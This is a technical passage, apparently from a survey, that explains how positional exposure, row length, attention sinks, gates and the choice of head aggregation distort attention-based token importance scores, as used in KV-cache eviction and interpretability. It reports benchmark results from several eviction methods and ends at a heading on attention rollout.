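ZipCache divides each sum by the length of the column, T − j + 1, which is close to the token's exposure. With even attention over 1,000 tokens, the first token's score becomes 0.0075, the 500th token's 0.0014 and the last token's 0.001. The first token's advantage over the last shrinks from a factor of about 7,500 to 7.5. Some advantage remains because the average for an early token includes the large weights from short rows.

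Multiplying each weight by the length of its row before averaging removes the rest:

R(j) = [j × w(j, j) + (j + 1) × w(j + 1, j) + … + T × w(T, j)] / (T − j + 1)

R(j) is the token's ratio to uniform, averaged over its column, so every token scores 1 under even attention.

As with single rows, the multiplication can mislead when a head does not attend evenly. Suppose a head always gives a weight of 0.2 to the token just before the latest one and the rest to the first token. Tokens 99 and 899 each receive 0.2 once, so their accumulated sums are equal. After 1,000 tokens, however, R is 0.02 for token 99 and 1.76 for token 899. R is higher for token 899 because its weight is multiplied by a greater row length and then averaged over fewer rows. R is also noisy for new tokens, since a single weight can greatly change an average over two or three rows.

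In *Evict3R*, Mahdi, Ayar and colleagues (2025) argue for both corrections in a model that reconstructs three-dimensional scenes from video and caches tokens from each frame as a language model caches text tokens. They point out that early steps have fewer tokens to attend to, so their larger weights would dominate a sum. But their printed formula divides each weight by the number of available tokens, which makes the small weights of later steps even smaller. With even attention over 1,000 tokens, the first token would score about 1,644 times as high as the last. Correcting the imbalance requires multiplying by the number of available tokens instead, as Mahdi and colleagues do in their attention maps to make later rows visible. If the program follows the printed formula, the harm is limited because the program never evicts tokens from the first frame and because the number of available tokens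 hardly changes once the cache is full. Mahdi and colleagues report no test with and without the correction.

A simpler solution is to add up the same rows for every token. AhaKV sums only the most recent rows:

S(j) = w(T − r, j) + … + w(T, j)

Tokens that entered the text before these rows all have the same number of weights, from rows of the same lengths, so neither cause of the bias applies to them. Tokens inside the window have fewer weights, but the program keeps them anyway. An analyst who has no cache to cut can also compare prompt tokens by summing over the decoding steps alone, since all prompt tokens receive weights from the same steps.

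The table shows what each score gives under perfectly even attention.

| Score | Token 1 | Token 500 | Token 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulated sum | 7.49 | 0.69 | 0.001 |
| Sum divided by column length | 0.0075 | 0.0014 | 0.001 |
| Weights divided by row length, then averaged | 0.0016 | 0.000002 | 0.000001 |
| Weights multiplied by row length, then averaged | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum over the last 32 rows | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.001 |

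Hauzenberger, Schmidinger and colleagues (2026), in *KVpop*, apply the exposure correction to future attention. They train a small network to predict how much attention a token will receive after it leaves a protected window of recent tokens. The training target is the sum of the token's later weights divided by the number of later rows, which can be computed because the whole text is available during training. The division corrects for exposure but not for row length. The protected window partly corrects for row length by excluding the earliest and shortest rows. But for texts of 16,384 tokens, the length used in training, and a window of, say, 256 tokens, attention spread evenly across each row would still give the first token a target 4.2 times that of the last.

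Position also affects scores that trace attention through several layers. *Attention Flows for General Transformers* (Metzger, Siber and colleagues, 2022) treats a model as a network of pipes. Each token has one node per layer. Pipes run from a token's node to its own node and later tokens' nodes in the next layer, and attention weights set their capacities. A token's score is the largest flow it can send to the node that produces the next token. An early token can route its flow through every token after it, while the latest token has only its own nodes. Metzger and colleagues therefore require a correction that gives all tokens the same score if all pipes have the same capacity. Their published divisor does not do this, because the token's own position cancels out of it.

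Dividing by T − j + 1 would meet the requirement in a model with at least two layers. It also works for even attention, where the uncorrected flow is (T − j + 1)/T. With 1,000 tokens, that flow is 1 for the first token, 0.501 for the 500th and 0.001 for the last, and the division makes all three 0.001. No row-length correction is needed because the pipes into the final node limit the flow, and they all belong to the same row.

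### What the corrections gain in practice

ZipCache keeps every token but stores the less important ones with less precision, using 4 bits per number for tokens with high scores and 2 bits for the rest. He and colleagues compared it on GSM8K with H2O, which kept 40% of the tokens, and with MiKV, which also mixes precisions but chooses tokens by the accumulated sum. These are the percentages of problems solved:

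| Model | Uncompressed | H2O | MiKV | ZipCache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 41.6 | 1.7 | 36.3 | 41.2 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 28.1 | 26.0 | 23.7 | 27.9 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 55.9 | 27.8 | 35.5 | 53.8 |

The comparison between MiKV and ZipCache is the fairer one because both gave the higher precision to the same proportion of tokens. However, they round numbers differently. When He and colleagues stored all tokens at 4 bits, LLaMA-3-8B's accuracy ranged from 49.8% to 54.7% depending only on the rounding scheme. The 18-point gap on that model therefore cannot be attributed to the score alone.

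Another of their tests bears on the row-length bias that ZipCache leaves in place. To save time, the program can compute its scores from a tenth of the rows. LLaMA-3-8B solved 52.5% of the problems with all rows, 52.1% with a mixture of recent and random rows, and 51.1% with only the most recent rows. Using only the most recent rows removes the bias because their lengths are nearly equal, but it brought no visible gain on this task.

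Gu and colleagues tested AhaKV on LongBench, a collection of tasks on long documents. They also tested SnapKV, which likewise scores tokens by the attention they receive from a recent window. The models kept 1,000 tokens, except LLaMA-2-7B, which kept 720. The benchmark scores are averages over the tasks.

| Model | Full cache | H2O | SnapKV | AhaKV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 41.9 | 38.9 | 41.0 | 41.6 |
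| Qwen2-7B | 42.5 | 36.2 | 41.3 | 41.8 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 27.3 | 24.5 | 26.4 | 26.8 |
| Gemma-7B | 33.3 | 31.1 | 32.4 | 33.1 |

Both window methods beat the accumulated sum on every model. The difference was largest on passage retrieval, where the relevant passage could be anywhere. Qwen2-7B scored 22.7 on this task with H2O and 38.3 with AhaKV. On summarisation, H2O did better than AhaKV with three of the four models, so favouring the opening may do little harm there.

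Besides changing which rows are summed, AhaKV sharpens each row before summing by multiplying the dot products by λ = √(2 ln(t/k)/d), where k is the budget and d the number of entries in a query. If the scores follow a bell curve, the row's expected entropy is then ln k, the entropy of attention spread evenly over k tokens. For t = 10,000 tokens, k = 1,000 and d = 128, λ is 0.19, about twice the usual factor of 1/√128. Sharpening preserves the order of tokens within a row but gives a single large weight more influence on the sum. AhaKV then multiplies each sum by the squared length of the token's value vector, smoothed over neighbouring tokens, because a large weight on a short value vector adds little to the head's output.

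Gu and colleagues removed each component of AhaKV in turn and tested LLaMA-2-7B on five LongBench datasets. The average score fell from 50.6 to 49.3 without the restriction to recent rows, to 49.8 without the sharpening and to 49.1 without the value vectors. Equalising exposure through the restriction therefore contributed about as much as using the value vectors, a correction unrelated to position. The ablation is also limited evidence about long outputs, because AhaKV goes back to adding each new row to a running total during generation, so generated tokens again differ in exposure.

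### Giving recent steps more weight

Even a perfectly corrected average counts a weight from 5,000 steps ago as much as one from the previous step. A token that the model attended to heavily early on can therefore keep a high score long after it has become irrelevant. A short window avoids this, but it gives a low score to a token that the model is not attending to now but will attend to again later.

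In *G-KV*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how much attention shifts as a model works through a problem. They ran DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model trained to reason at length before answering, on problems from the AMC 2023 maths competition. They split the last 512 tokens of each output into four windows and listed the tokens that received the most attention from each window. The last window's list differed from each of the earlier ones, and the difference was larger when the lists were shorter. When each list contained 55% of the tokens, the three earlier lists together covered about 95% of the last one. Three random lists of that length would cover 91%, so most of the overlap comes from the length of the lists, although Liao and colleagues take it as evidence that important tokens tend to have received attention before.

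Their method, G-KV, reviews the cache after every 128 new tokens. It averages the attention that each cached token receives from the latest 16 tokens and divides by the highest such average in the same head. Let S be the result, α a number between 0 and 1, and F the score that the program carries forward. Liao and colleagues tested three ways of updating F:

- running maximum: new F = the larger of α × old F and S
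- moving average: new F = α × old F + (1 − α) × S
- decayed sum: new F = α × old F + S

Dividing by the highest average makes windows from different points in the text comparable, because it largely cancels out dilution. But every token's score then depends on the one token with the highest average. If an attention sink receives 0.9 of the weight in one window and 0.3 in the next, a token with a steady weight of 0.03 sees its normalised score rise from about 0.03 to 0.10.

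The update rules treat occasional and steady attention differently. The table shows two hypothetical tokens over four windows with α = 0.8. S is 0, 0, 1 and 0 for one token, and 0.3 in every window for the other.

| Rule | Occasional attention | Steady attention | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last window only | 0 | 0.30 | Steady |
| Running maximum | 0.80 | 0.30 | Occasional |
| Moving average | 0.16 | 0.30 | Steady |
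| Decayed sum | 0.80 | 0.89 | Steady |

Decay also limits how much a token's age can raise its score. If S is constant, the decayed sum levels off at S/(1 − α), so at α = 0.8 age can raise the score by a factor of at most 5, whereas an undecayed sum would keep growing. A moving average that starts from the token's first score doesn't have this bias.

With a budget of 512 tokens, all three rules solved more AMC problems than the last window alone, though the moving average did slightly worse than the other two. This fits the idea that models return to some tokens only occasionally. Liao and colleagues chose the running maximum for G-KV and combined it with an existing penalty for redundant tokens. When they capped the output at 4,096 tokens, G-KV solved 45.0% of the AMC problems with a budget of 512, 54.2% with 1,024 and 59.8% with 2,048. On the harder AIME 2024 competition, it solved 11.6%,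 18.6% and 23.0% with the same budgets.

The rules also keep tokens from different parts of the text. H2O concentrates on the beginning. In the AMC tests, methods that use only the latest window kept mostly tokens near the end, while G-KV's selection was spread more evenly. Liao and colleagues attribute the bias towards the end to the similarity between neighbouring passages and to rotary position encoding, a common way of representing word order that tends to favour nearby tokens. Attending to nearby text may be useful for a head, so an even spread does not in itself make a selection better.

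KVpop also includes decay, lowering a token's predicted score by a fixed amount each time it ages by a set number of positions, at a rate each head learns for itself. In a sample from a maths solution, it dropped plain numbers more often than words and symbols that express the reasoning, such as "Thus", "multiplies" and the equals sign. Hauzenberger and colleagues tested it on AIME and HMMT competition problems with a cache budget of 2,048 tokens. Qwen3-4B solved 44% on average with KVpop, compared with 45% with a full cache and 26% with TOVA, which ranks tokens by the latest token's attention. But TOVA involves no training, whereas KVpop learns which tokens to keep and also trains the model to work with a reduced cache. A version of Qwen3-4B that received similar training but kept only the opening and the most recent tokens solved 33%, so the learned selection accounts for 11 of the 18 points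 between KVpop and TOVA. The experiments do not show how much of that 11-point gain is due to the exposure correction.

### A direct comparison of update rules

Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for Aggressive Decoding-Time KV Eviction?*, varied only the update rule. They deleted 90% of the cache after the model had processed the whole prompt. They tested on LongBench and RULER, a set of 13 artificial tasks, many of which require finding facts hidden in a long text. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B with a moving average at different values of α. At α = 0, only the latest score counts.

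| Rule | LongBench | RULER |
|---|---|---|
| Full cache | 45.9 | 94.6 |
| α = 0 | 42.1 | 54.0 |
| α = 0.3 | 43.3 | 63.6 |
| α = 0.8 | 43.9 | 75.6 |
| α = 0.95 | 44.0 | 78.7 |

A longer memory helped a lot on RULER and slightly on LongBench. Compared with the moving average at α = 0.8, the accumulated sum scored 2 points higher on RULER with Llama-3.1-8B but 7.7 points lower with Qwen2.5-7B. H2O's rule is therefore not always worse, at least when scoring begins only after the prompt. All prompt tokens can then receive attention at the same number of steps, which removes most of the bias.

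The value of α affects averaging across layers as well as memory over time. The program keeps one running score per token and updates it after each layer that it compresses, so the score changes many times within a single decoding step. If all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B take part, then at α = 0.8 a score retains only 0.8³², or 0.08%, of its original weight by the same layer of the next step. At α = 0.95, it retains 19%. Much of the apparent benefit of memory may therefore come from averaging over several layers of the same step, since at α = 0 the program uses only the last layer. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not separate the two effects.

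Another result suggests that memory over time matters little on LongBench. Zeng and colleagues ranked the prompt tokens only at the first decoding step. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 44.70 over eight tasks, compared with 44.67 when they updated the ranking at every step. On LongBench-v2, a harder successor, 97.6% of the examples gave the same result whichever update rule they used. These benchmarks mostly pair a long prompt with one question, so the relevant tokens are largely settled when the answer begins. Zeng and colleagues warn that a frozen ranking could fail in long conversations or when a short prompt leads to a long output, the situation G-KV addresses.

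They also tested changes to the score itself. Multiplying the weights by the length of the value vectors, much as AhaKV does, hardly changed the order of the tokens. The rank correlation with plain attention was about 0.97, and the LongBench average with Qwen2.5-7B moved by no more than 0.33 points. KeyDiff, which ranks tokens by the geometry of their keys, had a correlation of 0.49 with attention and lost roughly 9 to 14 points. A rescaling that preserves the ranking may therefore change a chart of attention considerably and still leave the selected tokens the same.

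### Accuracy after eviction as evidence of importance

Comparisons with random eviction show that attention contains information about which tokens a model needs. When 90% of the cache was evicted, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 12.5 on LongBench with random eviction and 46.0 with eviction based on the moving average of attention. Such comparisons tell us little unless the remaining cache is small. When Mahdi and colleagues kept half of the cache in their video model, the reconstruction error was 0.057 with attention-based eviction and 0.058 with random eviction. When they kept a tenth, the errors were 0.106 and 0.239.

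A program may be accurate without having found the most important tokens, because a different selection may do nearly as well. Zeng and colleagues trained a small scorer whose ranking was almost unrelated to attention, with a correlation of about 0.05. Its selection and the attention-based one shared only about 8% of their combined tokens. The scorer still lost only 1.9 points on LongBench, but it lost 45 on RULER. Dropping tokens does less harm in ordinary documents, which repeat information and offer several ways to reach an answer, than when a fact appears in only one sentence.

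A token may have influenced the answer even if deleting it from the cache does no harm. The model has usually processed the whole prompt before a program evicts any of it, so the keys and values of later tokens may already contain information from the deleted token, and the answer can still depend on it through them.

A loss of accuracy is ambiguous too, since the model may not be used to gaps in its cache. Liao and colleagues tested this by training DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on maths problems, once with a full cache and once with G-KV deleting tokens from it. They evaluated both models with G-KV. With a budget of 512 tokens, the model trained with a full cache solved 47.7% of the AMC problems and the other solved 51.0%. With 1,024 tokens, the figures were 56.8% and 61.7%. Both models used the same eviction rule, so the difference reflects how well each had learned to work with an incomplete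 cache.

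## Attention sinks and what happens when they are removed

Attention sinks, tokens that receive a large attention weight but carry little content, affect nearly every measure described so far. The first token is usually a sink and usually part of the prompt, so a curve of attention to the prompt may mostly show attention to that one token.

### How large sinks are

*Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a conventional model gave its first token 46.7% of the attention, averaged over all layers, and 83% in layer 21. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) measures an average weight of 0.563 on the first token of 40-token texts. This average covers only the attention rows for tokens in the second half of each text and excludes layers where sinks are known to be weak. Uniform attention would give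 the first token about 0.034 in those rows, so the measured weight was roughly 17 times as large.

*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) reports the percentage of heads that have a sink rather than an average weight. A head has a sink on the first token if the average of that token's column, the same exposure correction that ZipCache uses, exceeds 0.3. By this definition, 99% of the heads in LLaMA-3-8B and 77% in GPT2-XL have a sink on the first token. The percentage tends to fall in longer texts, so the paper compares models at a fixed length, such as 64 tokens. A head that attends evenly scores only 0.074 at 64 tokens, but it would exceed 0.3 in a text of nine tokens or fewer because the weights in the first few rows are so large.

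The content of the text has little effect on whether the first token becomes a sink. When Gu and colleagues fed LLaMA-3-8B random tokens, 91% of its heads still had a sink on the first one, but the figure dropped to zero when they repeated a single token throughout the text. They prove that in models of this type all the repeated tokens have identical internal representations. Every copy therefore acts as a sink just as the first does, and the attention weight is spread among them.

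### Why heads use sinks

The softmax makes a head's attention weights sum to 1 at every step, even if nothing in the text is relevant to the head. The model adds the head's output to the current token's representation, so a head with nothing to contribute needs an output close to zero. It can achieve this by placing nearly all its weight on a token whose value vector is very short. In LLaMA-3-8B, Gu and colleagues found that the first token's value vectors are much shorter than the average for other tokens. Its keys are also short, but they point in nearly the same direction as the queries of later tokens, so the first token still gets a high score.

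To test this account, Gu and colleagues trained models of about 60 million parameters with altered attention. In one version, every head had an extra learned key that belonged to no token and whose value was fixed at zero. In others, they replaced the softmax with a sigmoid, which turns each score into a number between 0 and 1 independently of the other scores.

| Attention design | Heads with a sink on the extra key | Heads with a sink on the first token | Validation loss |
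|---|---|---|---|
| Standard softmax | – | 18.2% | 3.73 |
| Softmax, extra key with zero value | 73.3% | 0.0% | 3.72 |
| Softmax, extra key with a long fixed value | 1.5% | 25.9% | 3.71 |
| Sigmoid, weights need not sum to 1 | – | 0.4% | 3.70 |
| Sigmoid, weights rescaled to sum to 1 | – | 30.2% | 3.74 |

The sink moved to the extra key when that key had no effect on the output, and returned to the first token when it did. Sinks nearly vanished in the sigmoid model without a fixed total and came back in the one with it, which suggests that the fixed total is at least part of the cause. In models with a billion parameters, the sigmoid without a fixed total also cut the proportion of heads with a sink from 45.1% to 2.5%, though validation loss was slightly worse, at 3.10 compared with 3.07.

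The fixed total of the attention weights explains why a head needs a sink, but not why the first token becomes one. In *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) trace the first token's role to a small circuit in two blocks of the model and conclude that this role arises from the structure of causal attention alone. The first token is the only one that attends solely to itself, so a model can identify it whatever word it is.

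Ran-Milo and colleagues found a different circuit in the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, which adds a learned vector for each position to the token at that position. Each head also adds a constant vector, the query bias, to every query. The query bias gives each token a bonus that depends on its key but not on the current query. Unlike the effect of the key bias, this bonus does not cancel out, and it is exceptionally large for the first position. Removing the query bias lowered the weight on the first token from 0.563 to 0.251. Replacing the first token's position vector with that of the second lowered it to 0.017. Erasing the first token's identity while keeping its position left it almost unchanged at 0.561.

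Other models have attention sinks even though they lack a query bias or position vectors, so Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that different architectures produce sinks in different ways. A sink in a new model may therefore appear in a different place or respond differently to the same intervention.

### Changing the value and changing the routing

Researchers can disable a sink by changing its value vector or by stopping the head from attending to it, and the effects are very different. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.9 to a sink whose value vector is zero and 0.1 to all other tokens combined. Setting the sink's value vector to zero changes nothing. Blocking attention to the sink makes the softmax spread the whole weight over the other tokens, so the head's output becomes ten times as large at a step where it was close to zero.

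Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, tried both interventions on vision transformers, which process patches of an image instead of words. One of the two kinds of sink they identified, the "do nothing" sink, has a very short value vector, less than a fifth of the usual length in the largest model they examined. Setting these vectors to zero hardly changed the model's final representations, while blocking attention to the sinks or giving the sinks ordinary value vectors changed them much more. We would expect this if the heads were using the sinks to output almost nothing.

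"Broadcast" sinks have value vectors of ordinary length, and the head adds roughly the same vector to many tokens. Zeroing the sink's value changed the final representations substantially, and so did blocking attention to the sink. But the broadcast vector seemed to contain little about the particular image, because swapping in a sink value from another image did much less damage than inserting an ordinary value.

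These experiments did not include language models, where the causal mask keeps information about the rest of the prompt out of the first token's value vectors. *BOS Summary* (2026) lifts this restriction by letting the first token attend to the whole prompt while the model processes it, and reports benefits for reasoning about images and text. In a model altered this way, the sink carries prompt information. A full stop in the middle of an ordinary text may also carry prompt information, since it can attend to everything before it.

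### Dropping the sink and rescaling the rest

The usual correction is to delete the sink's weight and divide the other weights by what remains:

w'(t, j) = w(t, j) / (1 − w(t, sink))

The new weights sum to 1 again, and the ratios between them are unchanged. They are exactly the weights the head would have produced from the same scores without the sink. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) uses this equivalence in reverse, changing the sink's score to change the weights. Adding the logarithm of a factor η to the score multiplies the sink's weight by η and rescales the row. Full removal corresponds to η = 0, which the software approximates with a very large penalty. Even a moderate penalty comes close to full removal, and *Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models* (2026) typically subtracts 10 from the score, which reduces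 a weight of 0.8 to about 0.0002.

The correction therefore describes a head with different attention weights from those the model used to write the text, when the sink was still in place. This matters when the sink's weight varies between steps. In the example below, the sink's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.8, while the weight on the rest of the prompt falls from 0.2 to 0.08 and the weight on the generated text falls from 0.3 to 0.12.

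| Measure | Earlier step | Later step |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the sink | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Prompt share, sink included | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| Prompt share, sink excluded, not rescaled | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Prompt share, sink excluded, rescaled | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The same two rows of weights can produce a rising, a falling or a flat curve, depending on how the sink is treated. Counting the sink as part of the prompt is the worst choice for most purposes, because the apparent return to the prompt then comes entirely from a token with no content. Any measure that sums or averages over the whole prompt, such as the lookback ratio, counts it this way by default.

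The rescaled share shows that the head divided its attention between prompt and generated text in the same proportion at both steps, but not that the head contributed less at the later step. If the sink's value vector is close to zero, the total weight that affects the output fell from 0.5 to 0.2, and the prompt's part of it fell by 60%. An analyst can show both the proportion and the drop by reporting the sink's weight next to the rescaled share. Multiplying the rescaled share by one minus the sink's weight recovers the unscaled share.

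Sinks do change this much in practice. In *Attention Drift*, Eldenk, Mohapatra and colleagues (2026) studied small drafting models, as Park and colleagues did. In a drafter for Llama-3.1-8B, the sink's average weight fell from 0.46 at the first drafted token to 0.08 at the eighth, while the weight on the most recent token rose from 0.14 to 0.31. Dilution cannot explain the sink's decline, since seven more tokens would lower its odds by only about 7% in a text of 100 tokens. Most of the apparent shift towards recent text came from the shrinking sink. The most recent token's weight more than doubled before rescaling, but when the correction is applied to these averages, it rises by only about 30%, from 0.26 to 0.34.

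Rescaling also magnifies the small weights left over in a head that attends almost entirely to the sink. If the sink has a weight of 0.98, rescaling multiplies all other weights by 50. Suppose this head gives 0.018 to the prompt and 0.002 to the generated text, while a second head without a sink gives 0.1 to the prompt and 0.9 to the generated text. The rescaled prompt shares are 0.9 and 0.1, which average 0.5. Summing the weights across heads before dividing gives a prompt share of 0.12, because the first head then counts only for the 2% of its attention that went to content.

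### Deciding which tokens are sinks

The simplest rule is to remove the first token. This works for Llama models, but Eldenk and colleagues found the sink on the second token in Qwen models and no visible sink in GPT-oss, OpenAI's open model family. The sink's position depends on training. When Gu and colleagues put random tokens in the first two positions of every training text, the sink moved to the second position. When they instead put one fixed token in the second or third position, the sink moved to that token. The rule also has a problem in models with a sliding window, because the first token eventually leaves the window. The oldest token still in the window does not normally become the sink, so removing it would delete ordinary text.

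Detecting sinks separately in each head avoids these mistakes but requires a threshold. If the analyst applies the threshold anew at every step, tokens near it will cause jumps in the curve. For example, suppose one prompt token's weight falls from 0.31 to 0.29 while the rest of the prompt keeps a combined weight of 0.2. With a threshold of 0.3, the token counts as a sink at the first step and as content at the second, so the prompt's corrected share jumps from 0.29 to 0.49. Choosing the sinks once for the whole text, for example from column averages, prevents this.

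A threshold on attention alone also cannot distinguish a sink from an important token. If a maths problem contains one number that every step of the solution needs, a head may attend to that number as steadily as to a sink. The length of the value vector helps distinguish the two.

Sinks can also appear later in the text, often on full stops and line breaks. *SAGE* (Shukla and Kira, 2026) deals with them in models that describe images. It uses a fixed list of tokens, including punctuation marks and conjunctions such as "and" and "or". Whenever the model writes a listed token, the method checks whether the preceding words match the image. Shukla and Kira chose this trigger because 88.4% of hallucination errors occurred within five decoding steps after a listed token. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how common listed tokens are. If one appeared every eight tokens, about 63%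 of all tokens would fall within five steps after one by chance.

A list of sink tokens is easy to apply, but it labels a comma as a sink even when a given head doesn't attend to it. As the text grows, the list also removes more commas from the generated text but no more from the prompt, so the correction takes an increasing amount of weight from the generated side of the comparison.

Some uses need a weight for every token, including the sink. In *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) train a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, using attention to decide how much each token counts. They ask the model which response is better and take the last layer's attention from its one-token verdict to the tokens of each response. After they rescale the weights within each response to sum to 1, the first token has a disproportionately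 large share. In one model based on LLaMA-3-8B, it held 12.55% of the weight, compared with 3.35% for the second and 2.55% for the third. In another, it held 8.25%.

Huang and colleagues thought these opening tokens were usually unimportant, but deleting them would have meant learning nothing from them. They therefore reset the first token's weight to the average, 1/n for a response of n tokens, and rescaled the others to sum to 1 − 1/n. In a response of 269 tokens, the average length of preferred responses for the first model, a first token with 12.55% of the weight drops to 0.37%, and every other token's weight grows by about 14%. The reset assumes that the first token is of average importance. If a response opens with "No" and the rest follows from it, the reset discards a meaningful weight.

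### Weighting by the size of the value vector

Instead of deciding which tokens are sinks, an analyst can weight every token by how much it adds to the head's output. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measure the length of the vector that each token contributes:

contribution(t, j) = w(t, j) × ‖f(x_j)‖

Here x_j is the token's representation as it enters the layer, and f(x_j) is its value vector after the head's output matrix has transformed it. The double bars denote the vector's length. The output matrix can stretch some directions and shrink others, so a long value vector need not produce a long contribution.

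Kobayashi and colleagues applied the formula to BERT, an older model that reads a whole text in both directions rather than generating it token by token. Earlier work had found that BERT attends strongly to punctuation and to the special markers that open a text and separate its passages. These tokens mattered far less when measured by contribution. For the separator marker, the rank correlation between the weight and the length of f(x) was −0.69, so the heads that attended to it most tended to give it the shortest vectors. The correlation was −0.34 for the opening marker, −0.25 for commas and full stops, and only −0.06 for other tokens. Frequent words also generally had shorter vectors, although their attention weights were no lower.

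The short values of the first token in LLaMA-3-8B suggest that the method will shrink sinks in generative models too. If the sink's transformed value in the earlier example has a length of 0.1 and all others have a length of 1, the sink contributes 0.05 at the earlier step and 0.08 at the later one, while the prompt's contribution still falls from 0.20 to 0.08. Unlike removal with rescaling, this keeps the decline visible. A broadcast sink, whose value has an ordinary length, keeps most of its weight, as it should. Rescaling the contributions to sum to 1 would partly hide the decline again, because the prompt's share would fall only from 0.36 to 0.29.

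Weighting by the length of a token's value vector multiplies the token's entire column in a head by one constant, because that vector stays fixed. This can change which of two tokens looks more important, but not the shape of a single token's curve over time. Zeng and colleagues found that the weighting left the order of cached tokens almost the same. The sink could still have lost most of its share, since one token among thousands has little influence on a rank correlation.

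The formula measures the length of each contribution but not its direction, so two tokens with long vectors pointing in opposite directions both receive high values, even though they cancel each other in the output.

### Gates and learned sink terms

Some recent models give heads another way to do nothing. In GPT-oss, each head has a learned number b that enters the softmax as an additional score without a token or a value, as Eldenk and colleagues describe:

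w(t, j) = exp(s(t, j)) / [exp(b) + exp(s(t, 1)) + … + exp(s(t, t))]

The weights on the tokens then sum to less than 1, and the missing part acts as the sink. This part is also diluted as more tokens are added. Suppose exp(b) is 100 and every token has an exponentiated score of 1. At t = 100, each token has a weight of 0.005 and the row sums to 0.5. At t = 900, each has a weight of 0.001 and the row sums to 0.9. Multiplying the weights by t, as for a normal softmax, gives 0.5 and 0.9, as if attention to every token had grown. Dividing by the row sum first gives a ratio of 1 at both steps, but discards the increase in the head's contribution. As with an ordinary sink, it is safest to report the row sum separately.

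The gated attention method of Qiu and colleagues acts after the softmax. It computes a gate between 0 and 1 from the current token's representation and multiplies the head's output by it. A gate near zero brings the head's output close to zero, regardless of which tokens the head attends to. With the gate, the average attention weight on the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, and in layer 21 it fell from 83% to 4%. Qwen3-Next uses a gate of this kind.

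The attention weights in each row of a gated head still sum to 1, so they no longer show how active the head is. If the prompt's share is 0.4 at two steps while the gate falls from 0.5 to 0.2, the prompt's effective share falls from 0.20 to 0.08, as in the earlier example with the sink. A raw curve from a gated model therefore resembles a curve from an ordinary model after the sink is removed and the weights are rescaled, and comparing the two models by their raw weights would be misleading. Multiplying the weights by the gate solves this if each head has a single gate. In the version that Qiu and colleagues prefer, every entry of the output vector has its own gate, so an analyst has to apply the gates to each value vector and then measure its length.

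Gated models also performed better. In a model with 15 billion parameters, the gate raised the MMLU score from 58.8 to 60.8. This does not prove that sinks are harmful, because the gate also makes the attention layer more expressive. Peng and colleagues instead made the sink form earlier in training. Their models also beat the standard transformer and performed about as well as models with gated attention.

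A model with gates can still have sinks. When Fesser and colleagues trained a vision transformer with gates, the "do nothing" sinks fell from 0.25 per image to zero, but the broadcast sinks rose from 0.09 to 3.80. Deleting the broadcast sinks on the assumption that they are empty would remove part of what the heads contribute.

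## Combining heads and layers into one importance score

A model with 32 layers of 32 heads gives every visible token 1,024 attention weights at each decoding step. An analyst has to reduce these to a single number to colour a prompt by importance or plot one curve per token. The method used to combine them determines which heads influence the number and affects how the number changes as the text grows.

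The choice of how to combine heads can make a token's importance appear to fall, rise or stay constant, even when no head changes how it distributes attention. Suppose that one of 32 heads always gives a certain prompt token a weight of 0.4, while the other 31 spread their attention evenly over all t tokens. The token's average weight over the heads falls by 39%, from 0.022 at t = 100 to 0.013 at t = 1,000. Multiplying the average by t to correct for dilution produces a sixfold rise instead, from 2.2 to 13.5. The maximum over the heads stays at 0.4.

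### Averages, maxima and scaled heads

With a plain average, the combined row still sums to 1, so each token's score is still a share of attention. However, averaging can hide a few informative heads among hundreds that attend mainly to a sink or to the latest tokens. Taking each token's maximum avoids this, but the maxima can add up to much more than 1. The maximum can also come from different heads at different steps, so a single curve may combine values from several heads.

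Another shortcut is to use only the last layer, as Huang and colleagues did when they weighted the tokens of preferred responses. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) gives a reason for caution. Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer model to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. They blanked out one token at a time, measured how much the probability of the right answer changed, and compared this with the attention in each layer, averaged over heads. The rank correlation was 0.69 in the first layer, −0.11 in the third and 0.29 in the last. By the later layers, the vector at each position already mixes information from many tokens, so a large weight on a position is weak evidence that the original token there mattered.

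Scaling each head before averaging gives all heads a similar influence on the result. Min-max scaling subtracts the head's smallest weight and divides by the range, so that the top token gets 1 and the bottom token 0. Z-scores, computed within each head, are an alternative. In this example with four tokens, scaling reverses the order of tokens A and B:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1, raw weight | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
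| Head 2, raw weight | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Average of raw weights | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Average after min-max scaling | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Average of z-scores | 0.33 | 1.24 | −0.76 | −0.81 |

Head 2 attends almost evenly, and scaling stretches a difference of 0.04 to the full range from 0 to 1. This is useful if the small difference is a reliable signal and harmful if it is noise, but we cannot tell which from the weights of a single step.

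An analyst who scales the heads also has to decide whether to recompute the scale at every step. Suppose a head's top token has a weight of 0.5 at t = 100 and 0.05 at t = 1,000, and its lowest weight is close to zero throughout. Min-max scaling at each step gives the token 1 both times and hides the fall. A single scale for the whole text gives 1 and 0.1, so dilution remains, and the short early rows largely determine the scale.

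A classifier can also learn a positive or negative weight for each head, as the lookback-ratio detector does. However, learning these weights requires labelled examples, and the weights are specific to one model and one task.

### Attention rollout

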